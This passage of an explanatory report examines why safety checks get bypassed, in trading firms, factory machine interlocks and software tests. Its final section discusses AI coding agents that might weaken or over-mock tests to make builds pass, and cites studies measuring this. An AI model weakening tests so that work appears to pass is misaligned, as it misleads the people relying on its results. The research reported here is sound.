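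About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled many trades and adjusted the prices of others. It paid a $7 million penalty and, like Knight, Merrill and Latour, neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

The employee worked in a monitoring unit called Mission Control. Goldman had switched to a new system the day before without telling that unit, as ThinkAdvisor reported in *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015). According to the Reuters report in The Star, the employee believed they had authority to lift the breakers, and no one objected. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policy on the breakers and that the responsible staff did not fully understand it.

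None of these accounts explains what the employee was trying to achieve. Someone who did not know about the new system might have mistaken the blocks for false positives and wanted to keep orders moving before the opening. That would be pressure for throughput, but it is only a guess. The documented causes are unclear authority and poor communication, and the number of alerts is not among them.

The investigation also found that Goldman calculated how much of its capital its trading was using only once every 30 minutes, and had no automatic way to stop orders if the total exceeded the limit. The firm knew the risk of a fast error and had installed circuit breakers, but its overall capital limit depended on these half-hourly figures.

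### Citigroup, May 2022

Too many warnings contributed more clearly to Citigroup's accident. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered $444 billion and dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA)'s 2024 *Final Notice* explains how the order got so far.

It was a bank holiday, and a tool the trader could have used to build the basket of shares was unavailable. The trader entered the order by hand and typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars. The trader then looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the system had substituted a price of −1, and the field read −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

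The window with 711 alerts appeared next and offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". One soft warning concerned the basket's total value, which was far over the $100 million threshold. But the missing market data affected this warning as well, so it displayed only a message that the total "cannot be found". Even reading every alert would not have revealed the basket's size. After the trader chose to override, a final confirmation window did show the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

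The checks and the trading algorithm then dealt with the 349 share orders as follows:

| What happened | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Later controls suspended them after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

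Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled everything at 9:10, about 14 minutes after placing the order. The firm lost $48 million. It did not sell more partly because the algorithm was designed to divide each order into small pieces and sell them over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the mistake.

Citigroup's hard block on individual share orders was set at $2 billion, but the average order in the mistaken basket was about $1.3 billion, so most got through. The average order in the basket the trader intended would have been about $166,000. The firm had no hard block on a basket's total value in London, although its New York desk had had one since 2013. Another hard block stopped any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it exempted orders that went through the firm's algorithms. The FCA concluded that either a block on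 the basket's total value or a volume block that covered algorithmic orders would have cancelled the entire basket.

A further control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. The 5% threshold presumably interrupted many harmless orders in those weeks, so they had a reason to raise it, but nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. The control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the FCA found it would have suspended more at the old setting. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the accident.

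Monitoring did not help. The team that normally watched these trades was on scheduled leave, and the team covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about large orders. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the trades, and followed up four hours later.

The number of alerts and the ease of dismissing them contributed to the loss, and the FCA faulted Citigroup for never reconsidering the design of the alert window. But the regulators put more weight on the lack of a hard block on the total, which would have worked however the trader responded to the alerts. They did not find that the firm had left it out for speed.

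The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018. In June 2018, internal auditors tested 19 controls in the business where the 2022 error later occurred, and judged that four were poorly designed. A month earlier, staff there had received alerts in a list that did not rank them by size or urgency. They did not notice that an exchange had rejected one large order until after the day's closing auction had ended, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup fixed most of the problems that its auditors and risk staff identified, but did not add the missing block. The two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

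### What regulators found in 2025 and 2026

Routine inspections cover more ordinary firms than the few large ones where the accidents happened. Several problems in FINRA's 2026 oversight findings closely resemble the accidents, though FINRA does not report how many US brokers had each one. It describes brokers that used unreasonable thresholds, excluded certain types of order from their price checks, or let an exchange set their financial limits. Others had no adequate procedure for changing a limit during the trading day, so staff could raise one without approval or a written reason, and nothing ensured that it was lowered again. Such temporary changes can last a long time, as Citigroup's pandemic threshold did.

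European regulators reviewed pre-trade checks in 2024, in response to the sudden fall in Nordic markets that had coincided with Citigroup's sales. In July 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) announced that most investment firms had them, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust" (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II*, 2025).

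The British findings were more favourable. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate pre-trade checks. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that failed one could not leave the firm. This is some evidence against the idea that fast traders generally do without checks, although ten firms is a small sample. The FCA started with the firms' own assessments, which can be wrong, as Knight's was when it concluded that the firm complied. But the FCA also requested data and held meetings about specific areas.

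The FCA's criticisms were mostly about responsibility. In some firms, no document clearly stated who was in charge of the checks, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. The FCA later disclosed, in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they made progress.

ESMA followed its review with non-binding guidance that addresses many of the weaknesses in these cases. Under the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a block does not count as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting an order. Changing a hard limit should involve the risk and compliance departments. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making the trader take an active step, such as re-entering the order's details, before proceeding. A Citigroup trader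 who had to retype the order would have had another chance to notice which field the number was in.

Another ESMA recommendation would have caught Knight's error. ESMA expects firms to apply size limits to the parent order as well as to each child order, and to total the child orders as the algorithm sends them, so that a repeating loop cannot exceed the original amount. Knight's counter had done much the same job until 2005. ESMA also wants market makers' quotes to go through the checks, which leaves less room for exemptions like those some US exchanges had given market makers.

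ESMA expects firms to record how often each check is triggered, to help show whether its limit is set at a useful level. If a limit has not blocked an order in a year, nobody may have made a serious mistake, or the limit may be too high to stop one, like Merrill Lynch's. A firm can find out which by testing the check with a deliberately mistaken order. FINRA similarly recommends that firms analyse whether their thresholds would stop mistaken orders in different scenarios, such as a large order in a stock that seldom trades.

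## Safety interlocks on industrial machines

Regulators blamed neglect for most of the missing checks at trading firms after 2011, but workers on factory machines more often disable checks on purpose. When German researchers asked safety experts and machine operators why, the most common answer was speed. Some workers, though, bypass a safeguard because they cannot do the job while it is active.

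### When an interlock gets in the way

An interlock connects a guard to the machine's controls. On a lathe, which spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, a switch detects whether the door is closed, and the spindle turns only while it is. European rules quoted by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, require many interlocked guards to keep the machine from running if a component is missing or faulty.

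Unlike a trading firm's pre-trade checks, which delay every order, an interlock adds almost no delay while a lathe makes one part after another behind a closed door. It gets in the way during setup and fault-finding. A worker setting up a tool wants to see exactly where it meets the metal, and a worker looking for a fault may need to watch the machine move, but opening the door for a better view stops the movement.

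DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a survey of people who mostly work in occupational safety. Asked when workers most often bypass safeguards, 63% named finding and clearing faults, 52% setting up and adjusting the machine, and 51% repairs.

### How common bypassing is

German accident reports did not record whether someone had bypassed a safeguard, so accident statistics could not show how common the practice was. The accident insurers' researchers therefore began a study of metalworking companies in 2003. A short questionnaire gathered general estimates, and a longer one covered about 200 machines on which inspectors knew of a bypass, according to *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The insurers' research institute ran another survey between 2020 and 2022.

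| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People giving estimates | 940 | 839 |
| Where researchers found them | Training centres and inspection services | Trade fairs, seminars, trade journals and social media |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently bypassed | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Temporarily bypassed | 22.7% | 17.2% |
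| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

The 2006 questionnaire asked about protective devices, which include fixed covers and light barriers as well as interlocked doors. Yet DGUV's press release applied the 37% to "all stationary industrial machines". Counting devices and counting machines can give very different percentages. Suppose a workshop has ten machines with three guards each, and workers have bypassed one guard on each of three machines. Then 10% of the guards are bypassed, but 30% of the machines have a bypassed guard. The press release also extended an estimate for metalworking to all of industry.

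The percentages in both surveys are averages of people's estimates, not counts of devices or machines. Those estimates varied widely. In DGUV's tables, the standard deviation of the 2006 estimates for temporary bypassing is 20 percentage points, almost as large as the average. Inspectors put the total at about 38% of devices, while safety specialists employed by companies put it at 32%. The specialists see their machines more often but may prefer not to think badly of their own workplace.

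Neither sample was random. People who answer a social media advertisement about bypassed safeguards have probably seen the problem or worry about it, which would make the estimate too high. But workers may restore a guard before an inspection, which would make the estimate too low. These errors could partly cancel out, but there is no way to tell from the answers.

The apparent fall from 37% to 27% is therefore poor evidence of progress. The later survey included industries where bypassing seems to be less common, such as chemicals, at 22.4% of machines. The estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6%, which is no lower than the old figure for metalworking, though it uses a different unit and includes woodworking. When asked directly about the trend, 57% of respondents to the later survey thought bypassing had become less common over ten years, and 18.5% thought it had become more common.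 These are still opinions, but they don't depend on comparing two surveys that covered different industries.

The number of injuries is even less certain. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year to bypassed safeguards and cites the later survey. But none of the survey's 16 questions asked for a yearly number, so the 10,000 must rest on some further calculation or data. Respondents said only whether bypassing had ever caused an accident at a company they worked for or supervised, and 26% said it had. The insurers' own web page, DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, gives a more cautious estimate of "thousands".

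The 2006 respondents' estimate implies a much higher number. They blamed bypassing for about a quarter of all machine accidents. German companies reported almost 677,000 such accidents between 1996 and 2000, so bypassing would have caused more than 30,000 a year. Machine accidents may have become less common since then, but the threefold difference between the two expert estimates is a good reason not to rely on either.

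### Why workers do it

The 2006 study asked its 940 respondents to explain bypassing in their own words. They gave 1,605 reasons:

| Reason | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saving time or working faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or performance | 226 | 14% |
| Poor design of the machine or safeguard | 177 | 11% |
| Making certain operating modes easier | 153 | 10% |
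| Making the work simpler or easier | 122 | 8% |
| Raising production | 118 | 7% |
| Not knowing or not thinking about the danger | 99 | 6% |
| Ignoring or underestimating the risk | 80 | 5% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

Pressure, higher production and saving time make up 43% of the answers. This is the best available figure for the share due to speed, but it overstates the share due to employer pressure, because a worker may save time either to meet a target or to finish a tedious job sooner. Only 14% of the answers mentioned pressure, or 21% counting every answer about raising production. The answers came mostly from safety experts explaining other people's behaviour.

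Inspectors filled in the longer questionnaire when they found a bypassed safeguard or when staff pointed one out, and they collected 202 cases. Faster work or higher productivity made up about 23% of the answers about the benefits of bypassing. But when respondents rated how much the safeguard interfered with the job, on a scale from 1 to 4, they rated interference with their view of the work higher (2.6) than interference with speed (2.0).

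These answers also have a weakness, because operators answered the questions about their own reasons in only 71 of the 202 cases, and an inspector helped in 40 of those. In another 87 cases an inspector answered, usually without the operator. An operator talking to an inspector might well blame poor visibility rather than admit to being in a hurry.

Across 68 cases, respondents estimated that clearing a fault would take an average of 59% longer with the safeguard working than with it bypassed. The estimates ranged from 0% to 600%, so a few very high ones pulled up the average.

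Where workers had bypassed a safeguard for setting up or for automatic production, some 30 to 40% of the machines offered no safe way to do the task without the bypass. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) also reports that workers could not use some special operating modes at all without a bypass. Old equipment was not the cause, since more than half of the machines dated from 1995 or later. The designers had left workers in these cases to choose between bypassing the safeguard and not doing the job, so it would be misleading to say that they gave up safety for speed.

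In 69% of cases, workers who had bypassed a safeguard for a particular task did not restore it when the machine returned to automatic production, although they could usually have done so quickly. Citigroup's pandemic trading threshold also stayed in place after it had served its purpose. The next person to use a machine may not know about the bypass, and about 5% of the operators in the study did not know that their machine had a bypassed safeguard.

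Operators also rated the bypass as less dangerous than inspectors and safety specialists did, with an average of 2.5 compared with 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers suggest that people who work on such a machine every day without an accident come to believe it is safe. That is plausible, though the inspectors could also have overestimated the danger on machines they knew less well.

### What managers know

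In the later survey, 51% of respondents said that a manager had known about a bypassed safeguard at a company where they worked or that they supervised. Respondents estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines in those companies, compared with 22.9% in companies where managers had not known. The estimates for permanent bypassing were 10.9% and 5.7%, respectively. Accidents were about twice as common where managers had known (36.8% compared with 17.9%).

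DGUV concludes that managers' tolerance has an immense influence on how often workers bypass safeguards. The link is believable, because a worker who expects no objection has less reason to keep a troublesome guard in use. But the survey is weak evidence for how strong the effect is:

- The question was whether a manager had been aware of a bypass, which is not quite the same as tolerating it.
- A company with many bypassed machines gives its managers more chances to notice one, so some of the link would exist even if managers had no influence.
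- Small companies had both more bypassing and more managers who knew about it. Their size might explain part of both.
- The same person estimated the amount of bypassing and described the managers, so a general dislike of a company could affect both answers.

In the 2006 study, respondents said that the company tolerated bypassing in about 60% of the 202 cases and expected operators to do it in 14%. Operators saw a benefit for the company in 83% of cases. Inspectors chose these cases because someone had bypassed a safeguard, so the figures are weak evidence about companies in general, but they suggest that management knew about many of the bypasses.

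The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, commissioned a study that found a similar attitude in workplaces with computer numerical control (CNC) machines, which cut material according to a program. The study, *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, reports that managers, supervisors and operators all regarded bypassing interlocks as commonplace, or "the norm". It was especially common on semi-CNC machines, which a worker can also control by hand. Workers usually bypassed interlocks when setting up, testing a new program, clearing away metal chips or removing rough edges from a finished part.

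The researchers sorted the influences on workers into three groups. Predisposing influences are generally what a person already believes or is used to, such as a belief that skilled workers don't need guards. Enabling influences, such as a guard that is easy to bypass, make the behaviour possible. Reinforcing influences, such as a supervisor's praise for fast work, reward it afterwards. HSE warns that the study was small and may not represent British engineering. The study's results support the German findings about which tasks cause trouble, but they can't be used to estimate a percentage for Britain.

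### The explosion at Sterigenics, August 2004

Accident reports do not always explain why someone bypassed a safeguard. *Dangers of bypassing safety devices*, an alert from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, describes a worker who became trapped in a CNC machine and broke several ribs after someone overrode its door interlock. The alert gives no motive. The record of an explosion at a plant in Ontario, California, is much fuller.

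The plant belonged to Sterigenics, a company that sterilises medical products such as syringes with ethylene oxide. This gas is toxic, and it can explode when it makes up more than 2.6% of the air. In each sterilisation cycle, a computer filled a steel chamber with the gas, waited, and pumped much of the gas out. It then removed most of the rest with several gas washes, which flushed the chamber with nitrogen or air. When a worker opened the door a few inches, a vent drew the remaining traces to a pollution-control device with an open flame.

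Early on 19 August, the control system reported that gas had not entered one of the chambers properly. Two maintenance technicians tested the empty chamber and found no fault. In their final test they used 125 pounds of gas, and everything worked. The technicians then asked their supervisor if they could skip the gas washes. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's report *Sterigenics* (2006), they were "eager to get the chamber back on line".

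The supervisor agreed and gave a technician the password that let the computer skip to the end of the cycle. When the technician opened the door, the vent carried gas from the chamber to the flame. The gas ignited, and the fire travelled back through the duct and caused an explosion in the chamber. Flying glass injured four people in the control room, and the damage disrupted the plant's work for nine months. Three to seven people usually worked in the area around the chambers, but nobody was there during the explosion.

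The first pumping removed only 55 to 60% of the gas, which left roughly 50 pounds in the chamber. The technicians and the supervisor believed that the washes only removed gas that the medical products had absorbed, so the step seemed pointless when the chamber held no products. Of the ten employees whom investigators interviewed, only managers and senior engineers understood how much gas remained. A 1997 training session had covered this without mentioning empty chambers, and the company hired the supervisor after that session.

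The technicians wanted to skip a step to restore production, and they mistakenly thought they could do so safely. They would probably have waited if they had known that the chamber still held an explosive mixture. CSB named two root causes, inadequate engineering controls and employees' poor understanding of the danger, and did not include haste. The accident is therefore a documented case of someone overriding a check to restore output, but a poor example of people knowingly accepting a danger to do so.

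The other protections could not make up for the missing washes. Sensors in the chamber measured pressure, so they could not warn the technicians about the gas. Detectors outside the chamber sounded an alarm after the door opened, too late to shut down the flame. The ventilation system was supposed to dilute the gas with four times as much air from other rooms. Investigators estimated that the chamber contained about 18% ethylene oxide, so this would still have left about 3.6%, which is above the lower explosive limit.

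Sterigenics and the plant's previous owner had missed several chances to find this weakness. A 1993 hazard analysis recorded "no effect" for a door opening with gas inside, assuming that automatic controls would prevent harm. It did not allow for someone with a password overriding those controls. After an explosion at a sister plant in 1997, the previous owner recommended gas monitoring and better interlocks across the company, but officials thought the Ontario plant was too different for the same accident to happen there. Some of Sterigenics' chambers had a device that could detect an explosive mixture, but this one did not.

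The same agency later investigated a fire at a chemical plant in West Virginia, where an interlock should have stopped staff from adding chemical residue to a tank before filling it with clean solvent and heating it. The trade magazine ISHN reported that intentionally overriding this interlock was a principal cause of the fire. Investigators also found that the company had not finished training its operators on a new control system. As at Sterigenics, a deliberate override coincided with gaps in staff knowledge of the equipment.

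### Predicting which safeguards workers will bypass

Designers can often predict where a safeguard will cause trouble. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, includes a matrix for estimating the incentive to bypass them. German researchers developed a similar matrix, which DGUV's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015) lists among the resources for manufacturers and employers.

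Each row of such a matrix covers one task, such as cleaning the machine or changing a tool. The designer notes which operating modes are available for the task and whether a worker can complete it with the safeguard active. If not, the worker has to bypass the safeguard or leave the job undone, and the machine needs a better design. If so, the designer estimates what a worker would still gain by bypassing the safeguard, such as speed, visibility or freedom of movement. The same safeguard may rate well for normal production and badly for clearing a jam.

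Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah expanded this approach into a tool with 72 possible incentives, including a lack of commitment by managers. The user marks which incentives apply to a task and whether each has a slight or a significant effect. The tool then rates the probability of a bypass as low, moderate, significant or high. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports trials at four companies.

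One row from these trials concerns a lathe with a movable guard. The task is adjusting the tool in manual mode. The company marked four incentives, which included the following:

- The guard made it harder to see the tool and the work.
- Bypassing the guard made the job easier.
- Workers had to remove the guard to adjust the tool, because the machine had no special mode for this.

The assessment tool rated the probability of a bypass as significant. If the lathe had a setting mode that let the cutting tool move slowly with the guard open, the worker could see the cutting tool and would no longer need a bypass. This would remove two of the strongest reasons for a bypass, though it might still be convenient because slow movement takes longer.

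The four companies rated 46 combinations of task and safeguard. Seven came out high, 13 significant, 24 moderate and two low. Five of the seven high ratings were for adjusting, programming, unjamming or troubleshooting a machine, which fits the surveys' findings about the most troublesome tasks. The number of incentives alone did not determine the rating. One company marked 40 incentives for maintenance on a press and got a moderate rating, while another marked only two for adjusting a coating machine and got a significant one.

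Safety practitioners at the companies found the tool useful, and one commented on how much the incentives changed from one activity to another. The researchers advised companies to also involve machine operators, because safety practitioners do not do the work themselves. The trials are only modest evidence that the predictions are right, because all four companies had volunteered and the practitioners judged whether the ratings fitted their own workplaces. Counting actual bypasses would be a better test.

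### Special operating modes

A special operating mode lets a worker do a particular task with the guard open while other limits apply. The machine might run at a quarter of its usual speed. It might have a hold-to-run control, which keeps it moving only while the worker presses a button, or an enabling device, a switch the worker must keep holding for the machine to respond to other commands. In the 2006 study, 13% of the respondents asked about improvements wanted a new mode of this kind.

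Such a mode exempts the machine from the normal check, but the manufacturer can design it openly and assess its risks. The mode can also end with the task. If the machine requires a closed guard whenever a worker selects normal production, nobody has to remember to restore the protection. This would address the 69% of cases in which workers left a bypass in place. Designers of AI agents could similarly narrow what an agent may do whenever they relax a check.

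The limits that remain when a guard is open must be strong enough to protect the worker. Some workers wanted a mode for watching the machine during production, with a slight reduction in speed and an emergency stop as the only protections. This mode would protect a worker much less than slow movement under a hold-to-run control, because an emergency stop works only if someone reaches it in time. But if a mode is very slow, workers may go back to bypassing the guard.

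Another solution is a safeguard that interferes less with the work. A light curtain stops the machine when someone reaches through a row of light beams, but it does not block the view. In the 2020–2022 survey, 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, and only 15% said the same of devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls. DGUV says this is because people generally find these devices less of a hindrance. They may also be harder to bypass, so it is unclear from the survey how much of the difference comes from convenience. A light curtain also cannot replace every guard, because it cannot stop metal flying out of the machine.

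## Skipped and disabled tests in software projects

Version control systems store every change to a software project's code, including changes that disable tests, so researchers can count disabled tests and measure how long they stayed off. Factory machines kept no such record of bypassed interlocks, so estimates of how many interlocks workers bypass rest on opinion. Developers' reasons for disabling tests are harder to recover, and the reasons they wrote down seldom include speed.

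### How tests hold back a change

An automated test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the correct one. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request (PR), which colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared code. A continuous integration (CI) server copies the changed code to a clean virtual machine, installs whatever else the software needs, builds the software and runs the tests. Developers call this whole run a build. If the project requires a passing build, one failed test blocks the merge.

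A common guideline limits builds to ten minutes, but builds at large companies can take much longer. *What helped, and what did not?* (Jin and Servant, 2021) cites earlier research in which Google's developers waited between 45 minutes and nine hours for test results. Mozilla estimated that CI also cost it $201,000 a month, according to *Which Builds Are Really Safe to Skip?* (Jin and Servant, 2022).

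A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the code. Its failures are false positives. If a project has 1,000 tests and each one fails wrongly once in 1,000 runs, about 63% of builds will contain at least one false failure. Running the build again to rule out a false failure doubles the wait.

Developers have four main ways to avoid a slow or flaky test:

- They can disable the test, which removes it from every later build until someone restores it.
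- They can skip the whole build for one change, usually because the change looks harmless. This is an exemption.
- They can merge a change although its build has failed, which is an override.
- They can run only some of the tests on each change. This is a form of sampling, though the software usually picks the tests most likely to fail instead of choosing at random.

### Disabled tests in 15 Java systems

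*How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 122,000 commits (saved sets of changes) made between 2015 and 2020 in 15 popular open-source Java systems. It found 3,111 changes that disabled a test or a group of tests. Developers did this by adding an instruction to ignore the test, removing the marker that identifies it as a test, or turning its code into a comment, which the computer does not run.

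These changes came from 949 commits, less than 1% of the total. The amount of test code in the 15 systems more than doubled over the same period, so the developers were clearly not giving up on testing. The study does not report what percentage of all tests they disabled.

Of 3,017 disabled tests that the researchers traced, 41% were still off at the end of the period. Developers had restored 30% and deleted 28%. The median time to restore a test was 39 days, but the tests still disabled had been off for a median of about 793 days.

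To find out why, two of the researchers read the commit messages, code comments and bug reports for a sample of the tests:

| Reason for disabling the test | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It failed, and developers were working on the bug | 81 | 25% |
| Developers were adding, changing or retiring a feature | 78 | 24% |
| It was flaky | 42 | 13% |
| No reason found | 32 | 10% |
| It needed manual setup, such as a password or database | 24 | 7% |
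| Outside software caused trouble | 21 | 6% |
| It was redundant or did not apply | 16 | 5% |
| It was expensive to run | 13 | 4% |
| It failed because of a bug that nobody planned to fix | 7 | 2% |
| It was slow | 2 | 1% |
| Other reasons, including mistakes | 11 | 3% |

Slow and expensive tests make up 15 of the 327 cases, so developers rarely recorded running time as the reason for disabling a test. Pressure to deliver is harder to rule out, because Kim and colleagues suggest in their introduction that developers may disable tests to meet deadlines, but have no category for deadlines in their results. A failing or flaky test can hold up a merge, and a developer who disabled one to keep work moving might well have recorded only that the test failed. Haste is therefore an assumed motive in most of these cases.

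The evidence of neglect is much stronger. Among 141 sampled tests that were still disabled, only 10% were waiting for developers to resolve a known issue. Another 22% had no entry in the project's issue tracker. The remaining 68% were still off even though developers had fixed the related issue. A disabled test stays disabled by default, so nobody had to decide to leave these tests off. German machine operators similarly left a bypass in place after finishing the task that had required it.

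Restoring a test often took little work. In 58% of the changes that brought tests back, developers did not edit the test. Flaky tests were a harder problem, and developers restored only seven of the 42. Disabling a flaky test removes its false alarms, but also any real failures it would have caught. However, a team that keeps the test may learn to ignore failures, so switching it off briefly can be sensible, though the team then needs a reminder to repair it.

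Some developers meant to replace an automatic check with a manual one. In Flink, a system for processing data streams, a comment beside some performance tests advised developers to run them by hand before each release. The researchers could not tell whether anyone remembered to.

### Continuous integration in name only

Developers can keep running a project's tests while paying little attention to the results. In *Continuous Integration Theater*, Felidré, Furtado and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of this in 1,270 open-source projects that used Travis CI, a continuous integration service. In 85% of the projects, at least one build had stayed broken for more than four days. Developers can easily miss a new fault while a build is broken, because the build is already failing. If they keep merging changes anyway, the tests no longer prevent faulty code from being merged.

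One such episode is an easy threshold to meet, since the data covered up to four years of a project's life. The smallest projects, with under 1,000 lines of code, took the longest to repair these builds, at 40 days on average. Some of these projects may have had nobody working on them.

The researchers also reported that about 60% of projects had infrequent commits, and so their developers were not integrating their work continuously. But they counted commits as infrequent if a project had fewer than 2.36 per weekday, the average for the whole sample. A few very active projects can raise an average, so most projects falling below it is unsurprising and is weak evidence of whether their developers took CI seriously.

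Test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, was available for only 51 projects. It averaged 79%, but was 4% in one Java project. A passing build means very little in that project, because a change could break the other 96% of the code without failing a test.

Felidré and colleagues measured symptoms and did not ask developers about their motives, so their study does not record speed as a reason either. Speed is also an unlikely reason for most of these projects, since only 43 of the 1,270 had builds longer than the ten-minute guideline.

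### Skipping builds and measuring what it misses

Developers are more open about speed when they deliberately skip a build. Travis CI let them do so by adding a short tag to the commit message, which left a permanent record. *Which Commits Can Be CI Skipped?* (Abdalkareem, Mujahid and colleagues, 2018) found that only 58 of 392 Java projects had ever used the tag. Of the 1,813 skipped commits, 52% changed documentation or other non-source files, but 11% changed source code, where a mistake is much more likely to break something.

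The researchers also contacted 512 developers for a survey, but only 40 replied. Among those who explained why they skipped builds, about 44% said that the result would not change, 36% wanted to save time, and 28% wanted to save computing resources. One said they skipped CI when something was broken and skipping would probably get it fixed faster. Three said they never skipped a build in the open-source projects they worked on, because those projects required one for every commit.

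Abdalkareem and colleagues turned five common reasons for skipping a build into automatic rules. The rules skip builds for commits that change only documentation, comments, formatting, the version number or files such as the version control ignore list. On average, they would have skipped 18% of a project's builds and saved 917 minutes of build time over the project's recorded history.

Jin and Servant (2022) found that the rules missed many failures, even though these changes look harmless. They replayed 82,427 builds from 100 projects and compared several ways of choosing which to skip. In the table, "missed" means a method skipped a build that would have failed. The figures are medians across projects.

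| Method | Builds skipped | Failing builds missed |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalkareem and colleagues' rules | 22.3% | 19.3% |
| Later machine-learning method based on those rules | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| Jin and Servant's method, safest setting | 5.5% | 0% |
| Jin and Servant's method, moderate setting | 12.9% | 4% |
| Jin and Servant's method, most relaxed setting shown | 34.8% | 19% |

Jin and Servant also divided the failure rate among skipped builds by the failure rate among all builds. A ratio of 1 means a method did no better than skipping builds at random. The original rules scored 0.96, barely better than chance.

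A build can fail after a documentation change because an earlier change had already broken the software. For each type of harmless-looking change, at least 64% of the failing builds followed another failure. Developers would often have learned nothing new from these failures, so the 19% overstates the harm of missing them. Other failures were new. For example, the rules treated build scripts as documentation, although editing one can stop the software from building.

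The zero in the table is a median, so the method may still have missed failures in some projects. Jin and Servant identified the safest setting from its results on the same 100 projects, so a team using that setting on new code might do worse.

Their earlier comparison covered ten methods in 14 versions, all meant to reduce waiting or cost. Some skip whole builds, and others skip individual tests, such as those that cannot reach the changed files. A third group only changes the order, putting the tests or builds most likely to fail at the front, so developers hear about many failures sooner and every test still runs. Reordering saves no computing, but a team whose main complaint is the wait could try it before giving up any checks.

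### Test selection at Facebook

Facebook went further and used machine learning to choose tests for each change. *Predictive Test Selection* (2018) reports that a model trained on past changes and their test results selected less than a third of the tests that depended on the changed code. The selected tests caught more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes, and the method halved the computing cost of testing. The percentage for faulty changes is higher because a faulty change often breaks several tests, and one failure is enough to reveal it.

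These figures are Facebook's own, but they come from a system in everyday use. Facebook said in *Predictive test selection*, a post on its engineering blog, that it had relied on the system for more than a year and that it skipped tests to reduce costs and save time.

*Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) reports similar results from a more recent system, which detected 97% of one company's failed tests over two weeks by running 15% of its tests. The researchers also built a version that detected faults better by analysing the code, but it took too much time and computing for everyday use, so speed was again a recorded reason for accepting a weaker check.

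Unlike a disabled test, a test that Facebook's model skips on one change is likely to run on the combined code the same day. The company still runs all the tests every few hours and can release only a version that has passed. If the skipped test then fails, engineers have to spend time working out which of several changes caused the fault, but the fault should not reach users through a release. The company can also use the full runs to count the failures the model missed. If that number rises, engineers can run more tests on each change.

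Smaller projects can get some of the same protection without machine learning. Skipping a build leaves the tests in place, so the next build that runs them also tests the skipped change. The skip tag in a commit message records who made the decision. A team could make disabled tests temporary too by giving each one an expiry date, after which it runs again unless somebody renews the exemption.

### Tests in code written by AI agents

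An AI agent that has to make a build pass can repair the code or weaken the test. Several studies from 2026 examine the tests in agents' pull requests, but none counts how often agents disable tests.

The closest evidence comes from *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in a follow-up study, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026). It compared 6,582 pull requests (PRs) involving an agent with 3,122 apparently written by people alone. The two groups included tests at similar rates, 42.9% and 40.0%. PRs involving agents more often added tests, while human PRs more often changed or deleted existing ones. This is some evidence that agents don't routinely delete inconvenient tests. But a PR shows only the finished work, and a human may have asked the agent to restore a test before submitting the PR.

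Agents may also weaken tests in a less obvious way, by using too many mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a fake payment service that accepts every card. Mocks make tests faster and more predictable, but a test that uses one can pass even if the software would fail with the real component. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' commits to test files added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Mocks are often appropriate, so the difference is only a possible sign of weaker tests.

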